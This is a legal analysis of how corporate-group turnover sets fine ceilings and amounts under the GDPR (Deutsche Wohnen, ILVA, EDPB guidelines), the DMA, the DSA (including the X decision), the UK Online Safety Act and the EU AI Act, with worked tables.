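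A Berlin court dismissed the case. It interpreted German law to mean that only a human being can commit an administrative offence, so fining a company requires a finding against one of its managers or representatives. The prosecutor appealed, and the appeal court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU rejected the German requirement that an authority identify the person who broke the rules before fining a company. An authority can fine a company directly if the company is the controller. The company is liable for violations by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, whatever their rank. The Court reasoned that if each country could add its own conditions, fines would deter less and people's data would be protected unevenly across the EU.

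The appeal court had also asked whether a company can be fined without fault. The Court held that an authority can impose a fine only if the controller infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. It rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council (the EU institution that represents national governments) that the GDPR left this to each member state. To establish fault, it is enough that the company could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have taken part in the infringement or known about it.

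The ruling on fault may matter for the AI Act. Article 83(2) of the GDPR, like Article 99 of the AI Act, lists intent and negligence only as factors to consider. The CJEU nevertheless inferred, partly from that list, that a fine requires fault, so a company fined under Article 99 can argue the same. The argument is somewhat weaker because Article 99 leaves more to national law.

The CJEU held that the concept of an undertaking is relevant only to the amount of a fine, not to whether or under what conditions an authority may fine a controller. If the controller is part of an undertaking in the competition law sense, the maximum fine is a percentage of the whole undertaking's turnover.

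The Court was less clear about fines below the maximum. It wrote that authorities must rely on the concept of an undertaking when calculating fines, without distinguishing the maximum from the amount actually imposed. The headline of the German press release, the CJEU's *Nur ein schuldhafter Verstoß gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung kann zur Verhängung einer Geldbuße* (2023), went further and stated that the fine itself is based on the group's annual turnover. A reader could have concluded that every fine on a subsidiary must be a fixed share of the group's turnover.

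### ILVA: the ceiling and the amount

The CJEU clarified this in *ILVA A/S* (2025), a case about a Danish chain of furniture shops that belongs to the Lars Larsen Group. According to the prosecution, ILVA kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers in breach of the GDPR between May 2018 and January 2019. The records included names, addresses and purchase histories. Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025) recounts that an inspection had found an older IT system with no deadlines for deleting data.

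Prosecutors followed the Danish authority's recommendation and sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), which took the group's turnover into account. In February 2021 the court in Aarhus convicted ILVA but fined it only 100,000 kroner (about €13,400). The court found that ILVA had been negligent, whereas the prosecutors had alleged intent. It also refused to consider the group's turnover, because the prosecutors had charged only ILVA and because ILVA ran its own retail business and the parent had not set it up merely to process the group's data.

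The figures below apply the 4% tier to the 2016/17 turnover figures in the judgment:

| | ILVA alone | Lars Larsen Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover | €241 million | €881 million |
| 4% of turnover | €9.6 million | €35.2 million |
| Ceiling | €20 million | €35.2 million |
| Fine imposed or sought on this basis | €13,400 | €201,000 |
| Fine as a share of the ceiling | 0.07% | 0.57% |

Counting the group raised the maximum fine by about three quarters, but the prosecutors wanted a fine 15 times as large as the one the Aarhus court imposed. Both fines were tiny fractions of the maximum, with or without the group. The practical dispute was therefore whether a parent's wealth should increase a fine that is far below the maximum.

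According to the CJEU, the maximum fine is a percentage of the whole undertaking's turnover, as in *Deutsche Wohnen*. The authority sets the actual fine separately, considering the factors in Article 83(2), such as the gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected and the degree of fault. None of those factors refers to undertakings, but Article 83(1) requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The CJEU held that a fine can meet those conditions only if it also takes account, where appropriate, of the recipient's real economic capacity. To assess that capacity, the authority or court has to consider whether the recipient belongs to a larger undertaking.

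The group therefore affects both the maximum fine and the actual amount. The maximum is calculated from the group's turnover by a formula that leaves no discretion. When setting the actual amount, the authority considers the group as one factor among many and must still balance the public interest in data protection against the company's rights. The same applies when a criminal court imposes the fine.

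On 2 September 2025 the Danish High Court raised ILVA's fine to 1.5 million kroner, the amount prosecutors had asked for. Littler attributes the increase to the CJEU's ruling, which it describes as requiring the fine to be a percentage of the group's turnover. But the ruling requires only the maximum fine to be calculated that way. ILVA's final fine was 0.02% of the group's sales, far below the 4% maximum.

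### A group-sized fine for one subsidiary

ILVA had argued that the group's turnover was irrelevant because the prosecutors had not charged its parent. The argument failed, but it has some merit. In competition law, the Commission usually addresses its decision to the parent as well, so the parent is also liable for the fine that its resources help increase. Under the GDPR, a subsidiary can be the only company legally bound to pay a fine that reflects the whole group's resources. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* questions whether this is fair to subsidiaries with independent boards.

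To decide whether companies belong to the same group, the EDPB applies competition law's test of decisive influence, including the *Akzo* presumption for wholly owned subsidiaries. The test concerns the parent's influence over the subsidiary's conduct on the market. The parent's say in how the subsidiary handles personal data is relevant to who the controller is, not to group membership. A parent's turnover could therefore be counted even if it left every decision about customer data to the subsidiary's own staff.

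The justification is deterrence, since a fine that would hurt an independent furniture chain may be trivial to one whose parent can cover it. This argument is persuasive when the parent does support its subsidiary, but less so when the parent may let the subsidiary fail or when the subsidiary's minority shareholders would bear part of the loss. Authorities can consider these facts when they set the amount, but the ceiling stays the same.

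Under the Board's guidelines, authorities can hold the parent jointly and severally liable for the fine. But the Board adopted the guidelines in May 2023, seven months before *Deutsche Wohnen*, and this option is hard to reconcile with that judgment. If the concept of an undertaking has no bearing on whether an authority may fine a controller, it is unclear how the same concept could make a parent liable when the parent is not a controller. An authority that wants to hold the parent liable has a stronger case if it can show that the parent helped decide why and how the group processed the data.

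Neither judgment deals with a company that changed owners between the infringement and the fine. In *YKK*, the cartel case about zips and press studs, the Court refused to use the buyer's turnover to cap the fine for the years before the purchase, because the buyer's undertaking was not responsible for the infringement in those years. A newly acquired company would want the same treatment under the GDPR. An authority could reply that the GDPR never holds the undertaking responsible, so the reasoning does not carry over, and that economic capacity naturally means capacity today. The company probably has the better case on the ceiling, since the Court has insisted that the GDPR uses the competition law concept of an undertaking. The authority probably has the better case on the amount, since even in *YKK* the Court allowed an increase for deterrence based on the new group's size.

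Once an authority knows which companies belong to the undertaking, the EDPB tells it to take net turnover from the consolidated accounts of the parent at the head of the group, where the law requires such accounts. Net turnover means sales of goods and services after deducting rebates, value added tax and similar taxes. The figure includes sales from all of the group's businesses, even those unrelated to the infringement. A diversified group could challenge this by arguing from *Sumal* that one group may contain several undertakings. The CJEU took its definition of an undertaking in *Deutsche Wohnen* from *Sumal*, but it did not exclude any part of a group.

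### The Board's five steps

The guidelines are meant to have authorities start from similar figures, but the final fines may differ. The EDPB says the calculation is "no mere mathematical exercise" and that the result can be any amount up to the ceiling. The numbers in the steps still show how strongly group turnover can affect a fine.

**Step 1** is to count the separate acts the authority is punishing. If a company infringes several provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine can't exceed the ceiling for the gravest infringement. For example, a data broker's infringements are linked if it secretly buys shoppers' purchase histories, analyses them and ignores requests for access. The authority fines unrelated infringements separately, even if it finds them in the same inspection. Each of these fines has its own ceiling, so the total can exceed 4% of turnover.

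**Step 2** sets a starting amount. The authority identifies the tier and then places the infringement in one of three bands:

| Seriousness | Starting amount as a share of the ceiling | The Board's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 to 10% | An online shop answers 5% of access requests up to three months late |
| Medium | 10 to 20% | Hospital staff who change departments keep access to their old patients' files |
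| High | 20 to 100% | A telephone company passes 4 million customers' numbers to marketers against its data protection officer's advice |

Seriousness depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, the kinds of data involved, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The top band is so wide that two authorities could agree a case is highly serious and still choose starting amounts that differ by a factor of five.

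The authority may then reduce the starting amount for smaller undertakings:

| Annual turnover of the undertaking | Share of the starting amount to use |
| --- | --- |
| Up to €2 million | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3 to 2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5 to 10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8 to 20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15 to 50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40 to 100% |
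| Over €500 million | No reduction |

Larger undertakings get no reduction because their maximum fine, and therefore the starting amount, already depends on their turnover. Reductions for smaller undertakings are optional, but without them a small firm's fine would start from the same amount as that of a company with hundreds of millions in sales.

**Step 3** adjusts the fine for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as earlier infringements, cooperation with the authority and efforts to limit the damage. In one of the Board's invented examples, a car rental platform exposes copies of customers' driving licences and then pays for replacements, which lowers its fine from €260,000 to €225,000. In another, a credit rating agency profits from charging people to see their own data, which raises its fine from €100,000 to €130,000. The Board warns authorities not to treat the percentage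 changes in these examples as precedents.

**Step 4** checks the result against the ceiling. The legal maximum limits every increase, including any that the authority makes in the last step.

In **Step 5**, the authority checks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can raise or lower it. It should not adjust for turnover again. If the fine looks wrong for the company's size, the authority should reconsider the starting amount.

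The table below applies the first two steps to an infringement of medium seriousness in the 4% tier. The companies are invented.

| | Independent company, turnover €8 million | Independent company, turnover €300 million | Subsidiary of any size in a group with turnover of €10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | €20 million | €20 million | €400 million |
| Medium band (10 to 20%) | €2 million to €4 million | €2 million to €4 million | €40 million to €80 million |
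| Share to use after the size reduction | 0.3 to 2% | 40 to 100% | 100% |
| Starting amount | €6,000 to €80,000 | €0.8 million to €4 million | €40 million to €80 million |

If the large group owns the company with €8 million in sales, the starting amount rises at least 500-fold, to between five and ten times the company's annual sales. Most of the increase comes from losing the size reduction, since the ceiling is only 20 times higher. An authority would probably find such a fine disproportionate for an infringement confined to one small business, and both the guidelines and *ILVA* allow it to go far lower. But it would have to use its own judgement to do so, because the formula doesn't distinguish a minor subsidiary from the core of the group.

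ILVA's case gives a rough check on the method, although the Aarhus court ruled before the guidelines existed. The final fine was 0.57% of the group's ceiling, close to the bottom of the low band. The same percentage of ILVA's own €20 million ceiling is about €114,000, which the reduction for a company with €241 million in turnover lowers to between €17,000 and €57,000. Under this method, counting the group's turnover multiplies the fine by between 3.5 and 12. The two courts' fines actually differed by a factor of 15, so group turnover could account for most of the difference, and the Aarhus court's milder view of the case may explain the rest.

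### WhatsApp and the Board's view of turnover

The Board took its position on turnover before either judgment, in a dispute about the messaging service WhatsApp. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country where it has its main European base leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the Board decides. The Irish authority led the case against WhatsApp Ireland, part of the group now called Meta, and the Board resolved the disagreement in Binding Decision 1/2021.

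The guidelines draw heavily on that decision. According to the passages the EDPB cites, turnover is relevant to the maximum fine, and an authority may also consider it when setting the actual fine if this helps make the fine effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The CJEU reached much the same conclusion in *ILVA* four years later, but made it a duty to consider the undertaking.

The Board also ruled that when several infringements arise from linked processing, all of them count towards the fine, not only the gravest. Otherwise it would make no difference whether a company had broken one rule or many. Article 83(3) still limits the total to the ceiling for the gravest infringement. The ruling matters more for large groups than for small companies, because a ceiling in the billions leaves an authority plenty of room to add to the fine for each further infringement.

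WhatsApp was fined €225 million, which Biometric Update's *New guidelines for calculating GDPR fines in the EU* lists among the largest GDPR fines as of May 2022. When the fine for a single set of linked infringements is capped at 4% of turnover, a fine of that size is lawful only if the undertaking's turnover is at least €5.6 billion.

### Large fines and ordinary fines

Fines on this scale are rare. ILVA, a furniture chain, received a final fine of about €200,900 for failing to delete old customer records. Enforcement Tracker's *ILVA A/S*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, ranks it as the 344th largest of 3,059. Nearly nine in ten recorded fines are therefore no larger than ILVA's. The famous cases account for most of the total in euros, but they are a poor guide to what a typical offender pays.

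The same calculation of minimum turnover works for the other large fines. The Amazon fine appears here because of its size, although a court has since annulled it:

| Company | Fine | Lowest turnover at which 4% allows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | €1.2 billion | €30 billion |
| Amazon | €746 million | €18.7 billion |
| WhatsApp | €225 million | €5.6 billion |

Few companies have sales of €30 billion, so a fine as large as Meta's, which Slaughter and May call a record, would have been unlawful for nearly any other business. This is true however serious the infringement, unless the authority could split it into several unconnected acts.

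A fine that is a record in euros can also be moderate on the Board's scale. For a group with a turnover of €100 billion, a €1.2 billion fine is 30% of the ceiling, near the lower end of the band for highly serious infringements. For a group with twice that turnover, it is 15% of the ceiling, the same percentage the Board would use as a starting point for the hospital that failed to update its staff's access rights.

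## How do the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the UK Online Safety Act treat groups?

The GDPR takes its concept of an undertaking from competition law, but three newer laws on online services each treat groups differently. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies, called gatekeepers, can use their power over other businesses and users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets EU rules on illegal content, advertising and deceptive design. The Online Safety Act is a UK law on harmful content, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom.

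### Undertaking, provider and qualifying revenue

The DMA has the clearest wording. It regulates undertakings, and it defines an undertaking to include all linked companies that form a group because one directly or indirectly controls another. The Commission designates an undertaking as a gatekeeper and can fine it up to 10% of the whole group's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, the same maximum percentage as for cartels.

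The ceiling rises to 20% for repeat infringements, according to Jackson's *Apple Faces New Penalties as EU Publishes Full Antitrust Decision*. The higher rate applies if a gatekeeper commits the same or a similar infringement on the same service within eight years of an earlier decision.

The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service and caps fines at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover. It does not define "provider", but it defines "turnover" by reference to the EU's Merger Regulation, which counts the turnover of undertakings. The 6% could therefore apply to one company's turnover or a whole group's, depending on how much weight a court gives to the word "provider" and to the cross-reference.

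The Online Safety Act uses a narrower measure, "qualifying worldwide revenue". The ceiling is £18 million or 10% of this revenue (R), whichever is higher:

ceiling = max(£18 million, 0.10 × R)

The percentage sets the maximum fine once R exceeds £180 million. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), R covers only a provider's worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of its services, which are those where people may come across user-generated content, search results or pornography published by the provider. A company that runs a social network and also sells phones would leave out the revenue from phones. If revenue comes from both regulated and unregulated parts, the provider has to apportion it in a just and reasonable way, as CMS's *Online Safety Act* explains.

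The British law also has express rules on groups. Under Schedule 15 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), Ofcom can address a decision to the provider alone or jointly to the provider and a subsidiary. The schedule has similar rules for parent companies, sister companies and individuals who control the provider. If Ofcom holds several companies jointly liable, Schedule 13 bases the 10% cap on the revenue of a group of entities that includes the provider. CMS reports that Ofcom then uses total worldwide revenue. Joint liability therefore raises the cap by counting both other companies' revenue and revenue from unregulated business.

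A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. A group has a turnover of 50 billion (in euros or pounds). One of its subsidiaries runs a social network and has a turnover of 2 billion, of which 1.5 billion comes from regulated parts of the service.

| Law and situation | Turnover that counts | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMA, first infringement | 50 billion | 5 billion |
| DMA, repeat infringement | 50 billion | 10 billion |
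| DSA, if the provider is the whole group | 50 billion | 3 billion |
| DSA, if the provider is only the subsidiary | 2 billion | 120 million |
| Online Safety Act, subsidiary fined alone | 1.5 billion | 150 million |
| Online Safety Act, group companies jointly liable | 50 billion | 5 billion |

The DMA leaves little room for dispute about how it treats groups. Under the DSA, the maximum fine changes 25-fold depending on the meaning of one undefined word. The difference is even larger under the Online Safety Act, but there it depends on a choice that Parliament gave to Ofcom.

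### Apple, Meta and Google under the DMA

The Commission imposed the first DMA fines in April 2025, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta.

The Apple case concerned the App Store. Gatekeepers must let app developers tell their customers about offers elsewhere and conclude contracts with them, free of charge. In *Case DMA.100109* (2025), the European Commission found that Apple restricted such messages and charged a fee on the resulting sales that went beyond payment for first bringing developer and customer together. It also found that none of Apple's three sets of terms for developers complied. The Commission addressed the decision to Apple Inc., the group's ultimate parent.

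Meta had required EU users of Facebook and Instagram either to consent to having their personal data combined for targeted advertising or to pay for a version without ads. The DMA requires a less personalised but equivalent alternative for people who refuse consent. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, the infringement lasted from March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta introduced a new advertising model.

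The Commission based both fines on gravity and duration. In Meta's case it also noted that the decision was one of its first under the DMA. Steptoe's *The Commission's First Noncompliance Decisions Under the DMA* notes that Apple's infringement lasted longer, from March 2024 until the decision. That is about 13 months, compared with 8 for Meta. Steptoe adds that the Commission has wide discretion over the amount, up to the 10% limit.

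In July 2026 the Commission fined Google twice on the same day. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports one fine of €460 million for favouring Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and another of €430 million for stopping developers from directing Play Store users to cheaper offers, much as Apple had done. Together they are the largest penalty on one company under the DMA, although Apple's €500 million fine is larger than either.

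According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google Ireland Ltd provides the search engine in the EU, but the Commission addressed the search decision to the American parent, Alphabet Inc., and all the companies Alphabet controls. The Irish company's turnover does not affect the maximum fine.

All four fines were far below the legal maximum. iDrop News' *Apple Hit With 500 Million Euro Fine For DMA Non-Compliance* puts Apple's ceiling at $39 billion, or about €36 billion at the average 2024 exchange rate. Meta reported revenue of about $164.5 billion for 2024, which gives a ceiling of about €15 billion. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover is more than €9 billion, so its 10% ceiling would be more than €30 billion.

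| Fine | Ceiling (10% of group turnover) | Fine as a share of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, €500 million | €36 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta, €200 million | €15 billion | 1.3% |
| Google (search), €460 million | Over €30 billion | At most 1.5% |
| Google (Play Store), €430 million | Over €30 billion | At most 1.4% |

These shares are surprisingly close, given that the infringements differed in kind and length. Alphabet had to comply from March 2024, but the Commission found in July 2026, over 28 months later, that its search engine still did not. Its infringement lasted twice as long as Apple's, but its fine was slightly smaller. This suggests that group size matters more than the official emphasis on gravity and duration implies. But with only four fines on three companies, the similarity could be a coincidence.

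### X and the meaning of "provider"

The Commission imposed the first DSA fine on 5 December 2025. It fined X, the social network formerly called Twitter, €120 million for three infringements. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, summarises the evidence behind each fine:

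| Infringement | Some of the evidence | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive design | X sold "verified" checkmarks after reviews that averaged 53 to 79 seconds per account | €45 million |
| Inadequate advertising archive | Users could not search by content or by who had paid, and each report took over three minutes | €35 million |
| Obstructing researchers | X had rejected 95.8% of applications for data by May 2024 | €40 million |

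The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) holds four addressees jointly and severally liable for all three fines: X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that operates X in the EU; X Holdings Corp., which indirectly owns all of that company; X.AI Holdings Corp., which has owned X Holdings since March 2025; and Elon Musk personally.

In July 2024 the Commission initially took the view that the provider of X consisted of Musk and every company he controlled, including SpaceX (rockets), The Boring Company (tunnelling), Neuralink (brain implants) and xAI (AI development). It called this the "Musk Group", which is not a registered entity. In its final decision, it limited the provider to Musk and the three companies in the ownership chain above X.

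Since the DSA does not define "provider", the Commission looked at the word's ordinary meaning, its context, the aims of the law and its drafting history. It concluded that a provider is any economic unit that provides the service, and that this unit may include several companies and a controlling shareholder. It argued that a local subsidiary often cannot change how a platform works, so if the parent takes the decisions, the duties must apply to the parent to have any effect.

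For the companies, the Commission relied on the *Akzo* presumption for wholly owned subsidiaries. Musk was the majority shareholder rather than the sole owner, so the Commission also gave evidence of actual control, citing documents about the purchase of Twitter and several of Musk's own posts. Musk personally announced the new checkmarks in November 2022 and commented on the decision to end free access to X's data in February 2023. These posts are fairly strong evidence because they concerned two of the practices the Commission was fining.

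### What X argued

X argued that only the Irish company could infringe the strictest DSA rules, because the Commission had designated only that company when it brought the platform under them. The Commission replied that it designates services under the DSA and undertakings under the DMA. The Commission also has no power before designation to demand the information that would identify every company behind a service.

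X also argued that lawmakers had deliberately written "provider" instead of "undertaking", and that only the company running a service can provide it. The Commission replied that "undertaking" is a term specific to competition law, and that the DSA is not competition law. This reply is awkward because the Commission then used the competition law test to identify the provider. The Commission's stronger point is that the DSA measures fines by the turnover of an undertaking.

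X also relied on *Sumal*, in which the Court of Justice required a specific link between a subsidiary's business and the infringement. X argued that the Commission had not investigated any such link for Musk's other companies. The Commission, citing the 2019 *Skanska* judgment, said that *Sumal* concerns subsidiaries held liable for their parent's conduct, and that no such link is needed when a parent is held liable for its subsidiary's conduct. It also distinguished *Sumal* as a damages case, although *Skanska* was also a damages case.

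*Deutsche Wohnen* gives X some further support, because the Court held there that the concept of an undertaking under the GDPR affects only the amount of a fine, not who may be fined. If the same were true of the DSA, the Commission could count the group's turnover but would need another reason to hold Musk and the holding companies liable. The comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR defines "controller" but the DSA does not define "provider".

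X.AI Holdings has taken these arguments to court. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EUR-Lex, 2026) summarises its claim that treating several companies as one economic entity is an exception to personal liability, and that the Commission cannot extend this exception to the DSA without a mandate from lawmakers. The company also objects to being fined for a period before it was incorporated. The infringements began in August 2023 and lasted 27 months, about 19 of them before X.AI Holdings became the owner in March 2025.

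This last objection looks like one of its best. In the *YKK* case, the Commission itself held the buyer of a cartel member responsible only from the date of full ownership. The Commission can answer that Musk controlled X throughout, so the economic unit stayed the same when a new holding company joined it. But it is hard to see how the new company could have influenced X before being created.

### Whose turnover counted for X?

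The Commission considered the relevant turnover to be that of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk", but it never calculated that figure. When it asked X for the whole unit's turnover in June 2025, X supplied only the consolidated turnover of X Holdings. X gave no figure for X.AI Holdings, and the Commission found none in public sources.

It did not matter in the end because, according to the European Commission, the three fines together were below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone. The published decision blacks out the turnover figure, but it must have been at least €2 billion in 2024 (€120 million / 0.06). The 6% ceiling applies to each infringement separately, so on that turnover the Commission could have fined X at least €120 million for each of the three. The largest fine, €45 million, was at most 37.5% of that ceiling.

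The Commission therefore claimed the right to count the turnover of Musk's wider business but did not use it. It also left unclear which companies that business includes. SpaceX does not appear in the section on turnover or in the final list of companies forming the provider. But the Commission quoted the Merger Regulation's rule for adding up a group's turnover, which includes companies controlled by whoever controls the company concerned. If Musk counts as the controlling undertaking, SpaceX's sales would be included as long as he holds most of its capital or votes, or has one of the other rights of control listed in the rule.

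The Commission had asked for the figures by simple request. It can also demand information by formal decision and fine a company that does not reply. If the fine had been closer to 6% of X Holdings' turnover, the Commission would have had to demand the figures by formal decision and say exactly which companies belong to the unit.

### How the Commission explained the €120 million

The European Commission gave reasons for the amounts in its decision, but no calculation. It considered the deceptive checkmarks particularly serious, because the DSA expressly prohibits such designs and they harm users directly. It rated the other two infringements as serious, since they mainly obstruct researchers and regulators. X's reach made all three worse. In the reports the Commission cited, the platform had between 94 million and 109 million monthly users in the EU, over twice the threshold for the strictest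 rules. The infringements had lasted at least 27 months, which the Commission classed as a medium duration.

The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and one mitigating one, the novelty of the law. X had argued that this novelty should rule out a fine. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that companies could then put off complying with any new law.

This reasoning does not explain why the Commission chose €45 million rather than, say, €30 million or €90 million. The Commission has published guidelines for cartel fines but not for DSA fines. It relied on case law that, in the absence of guidelines, requires it only to state clearly which factors it considered. X.AI Holdings is also challenging the adequacy of those reasons.

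The Commission did consider Musk's wealth in a general way. It wrote that the fine had to be significant to deter an economic unit of this size, and cited *ILVA* on the recipient's economic capacity. It then concluded that the fine was enough to deter the whole unit, although it did not know the unit's turnover. That conclusion is difficult to test, and a fine capped at 6% of X Holdings' turnover could be negligible for an owner with several larger businesses.

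Press reports at the time linked the fine less closely to the group. Eunews (2025) cited officials in Brussels who said that the amount reflected the nature of the infringements and was not calculated on total turnover, since the DSA calls for proportional fines rather than percentage ones. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and not based on the revenues of Musk's space and infrastructure businesses. Both accounts are consistent with the decision if they refer to the amount of the fine, but they would be wrong about its ceiling, because the Commission insisted on using the whole unit to set it.

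### Temu and AliExpress

Later DSA fines were larger. The Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million over illegal products. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve how it assesses the risk of such products and checks its content moderation. On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods. Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026) calls this the largest DSA penalty up to that point.

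Both marketplaces belong to large Chinese groups, so the Commission's view of "provider" allows for large fines. AliExpress's parent, Alibaba, reported revenue of about $137 billion for the year to March 2025, and Temu's parent, PDD Holdings, reported about $54 billion for 2024. If the whole group counts, the maximum fines are roughly €7.6 billion for AliExpress and €3 billion for Temu. Each actual fine is then about 7% of the maximum, roughly five times the share in the DMA cases.

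If only the marketplace's own turnover counted, the fine would be much closer to the ceiling. A fine of €550 million for a single infringement is allowed only if turnover is at least €9.2 billion. The meaning of "provider" is therefore more likely to affect the outcome for a marketplace like this than it was for X, whose fines were below the ceiling even on the narrower measure of turnover that X proposed.

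### Ofcom and AVS Group

Ofcom's fines have been much smaller. In *Porn provider fined for not having robust age checks*, Ofcom announced a £1 million fine on AVS Group Ltd, which runs pornography sites with millions of monthly visitors from the UK. AVS had a form of age verification, but Ofcom did not consider it highly effective. Ofcom gave the company 72 hours to fix this or owe £1,000 a day.

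Ofcom announced the fine against AVS alone, although other businesses appear to be behind it. Mondaq's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* cites a BBC report that TubeCorporate, which has an address in Belize, is the publishing platform behind AVS's sites. The BBC asked whether AVS knew about the investigation or the fine.

Ofcom did not need to count group revenue to fine AVS £1 million, because the Online Safety Act allows a fine of up to £18 million however little revenue the provider has. Joint liability would be more useful for collecting the fine, if AVS has few assets and a related company has more. But Ofcom would first have to show that the other company belongs to the same group or controls AVS, and a company in Belize may be no easier to collect from.

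The same is true of other early fines. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* notes that Ofcom's penalties have been well below the maximum. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan and the image host Im.ge a fixed £20,000 each, although 4chan had hundreds of thousands of monthly UK users and Im.ge had 855. In February 2026 it fined 8579 LLC, another operator of adult sites, £1.35 million, which Antoniou, of the University of Essex, describes as the largest fine yet for missing age checks. The group rules will matter once Ofcom fines a company with qualifying revenue well above £180 million, or one whose parent has most of the money.

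| Regime | Wording | Ceiling | Whose turnover | Largest fine so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Markets Act | "Undertaking", defined to include linked companies under common control | 10%, or 20% for repeat infringements | The whole group's | €500 million, Apple (April 2025); Google's two fines of July 2026 total €890 million |
| Digital Services Act | "Provider", undefined, with turnover defined through the Merger Regulation | 6% | The whole economic unit's, according to the Commission; X argued for the Irish subsidiary's alone | €550 million, AliExpress (July 2026) |
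| Online Safety Act | "Qualifying worldwide revenue", with express rules on joint liability | £18 million or 10%, whichever is higher | The provider's, from regulated parts of its services; the group's total revenue if Ofcom holds group companies jointly liable | £1.35 million, 8579 LLC (largest for age checks as of February 2026) |

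## Whose turnover would count under the AI Act?

The competition, data protection and platform laws give some guidance on corporate groups, through case law, a cross-reference or a definition. The AI Act has no equivalent. Its list of definitions includes neither "undertaking" nor "turnover", and its two recitals on fines (168 and 169) mention neither undertakings nor competition law. Other parts of the Act refer to competition law, for example by requiring market surveillance authorities to pass relevant information to competition authorities, but they do not concern fines. The Omnibus added definitions of small companies in July 2026 but did not fill this gap.

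The two main fining articles also differ in whether they use the word "undertaking". In the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 99, the percentage applies "if the offender is an undertaking" and is a share of "its" turnover. The European Commission's copy of Article 101 limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3% of "their" turnover, without using the word "undertaking". Article 75c, which covers the AI Office's power over AI systems, uses the tiers of Article 99 and therefore the word "undertaking" too.

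Suppose a developer has a turnover of €400 million and belongs entirely to a group with a turnover of €100 billion. The maximum fines would be:

| Breach | Only the developer's turnover counts | The group's turnover counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practice (7% or €35 million) | €35 million | €7 billion |
| Other listed breach, or any ground in Article 101 (3% or €15 million) | €15 million | €3 billion |
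| Wrong information under Article 99 (1% or €7.5 million) | €7.5 million | €1 billion |
| Daily penalty under Article 75c (5% of average daily turnover) | €55,000 | €13.7 million |

In the second row, 3% of the developer's own turnover is €12 million, so the higher fixed sum of €15 million applies. Counting the group's turnover multiplies the ceiling by 200. The last row has a separate ambiguity, because the limit on daily penalties refers to "worldwide annual turnover" without specifying whose.

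### Article 99 and the offender as an undertaking

Article 99 uses almost the same formula as Article 83 of the GDPR, and the Court of Justice has held in *Deutsche Wohnen* and *ILVA* that the GDPR's percentage applies to the turnover of the whole economic unit. The Court often reads the same formula the same way in related laws, and a company can easily break both laws with one AI system.

The drafting history also supports this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the percentage to an offender that was a "company". The final text uses "undertaking" instead, which looks like a deliberate move from a single legal person to the competition law term. But the change may have been meant only to tidy the wording. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and in German, for example, the legal term for an undertaking (*Unternehmen*) is also the everyday word for a company.

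Article 99's requirement that penalties be effective, proportionate and dissuasive is also an argument for counting more than the developer's own turnover. If only the developer's sales counted, a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few customers. This would be particularly easy with AI, because a research subsidiary may sell mostly to its sister companies, at prices the group sets.

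A company fined under Article 99 could argue on several grounds that only its own turnover counts. Lawmakers knew the GDPR but did not copy its recital 150, which contains the reference to competition law on which the Court relied. The 2024 recitals use "undertakings" loosely, to mean businesses in general. Article 99 also ties the percentage more closely to the offender than the GDPR does, because the offender itself must be the undertaking and the turnover must be "its" turnover. The offender is normally a provider or deployer, which is a single company.

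The company could also argue that penalties must be foreseeable, because Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the law to define offences and penalties. On this argument, a court should not interpret an unclear text broadly to increase a penalty 200-fold.

These replies are reasonable but probably not enough. The Court has long accepted that case law can clarify a penalty provision, provided that a company could have foreseen the result with legal advice. A lawyer advising an AI developer in 2026 would know how the Court interprets almost identical words in the GDPR. The point about grammar is also much weaker in competition law, where the economic unit is itself the offender.

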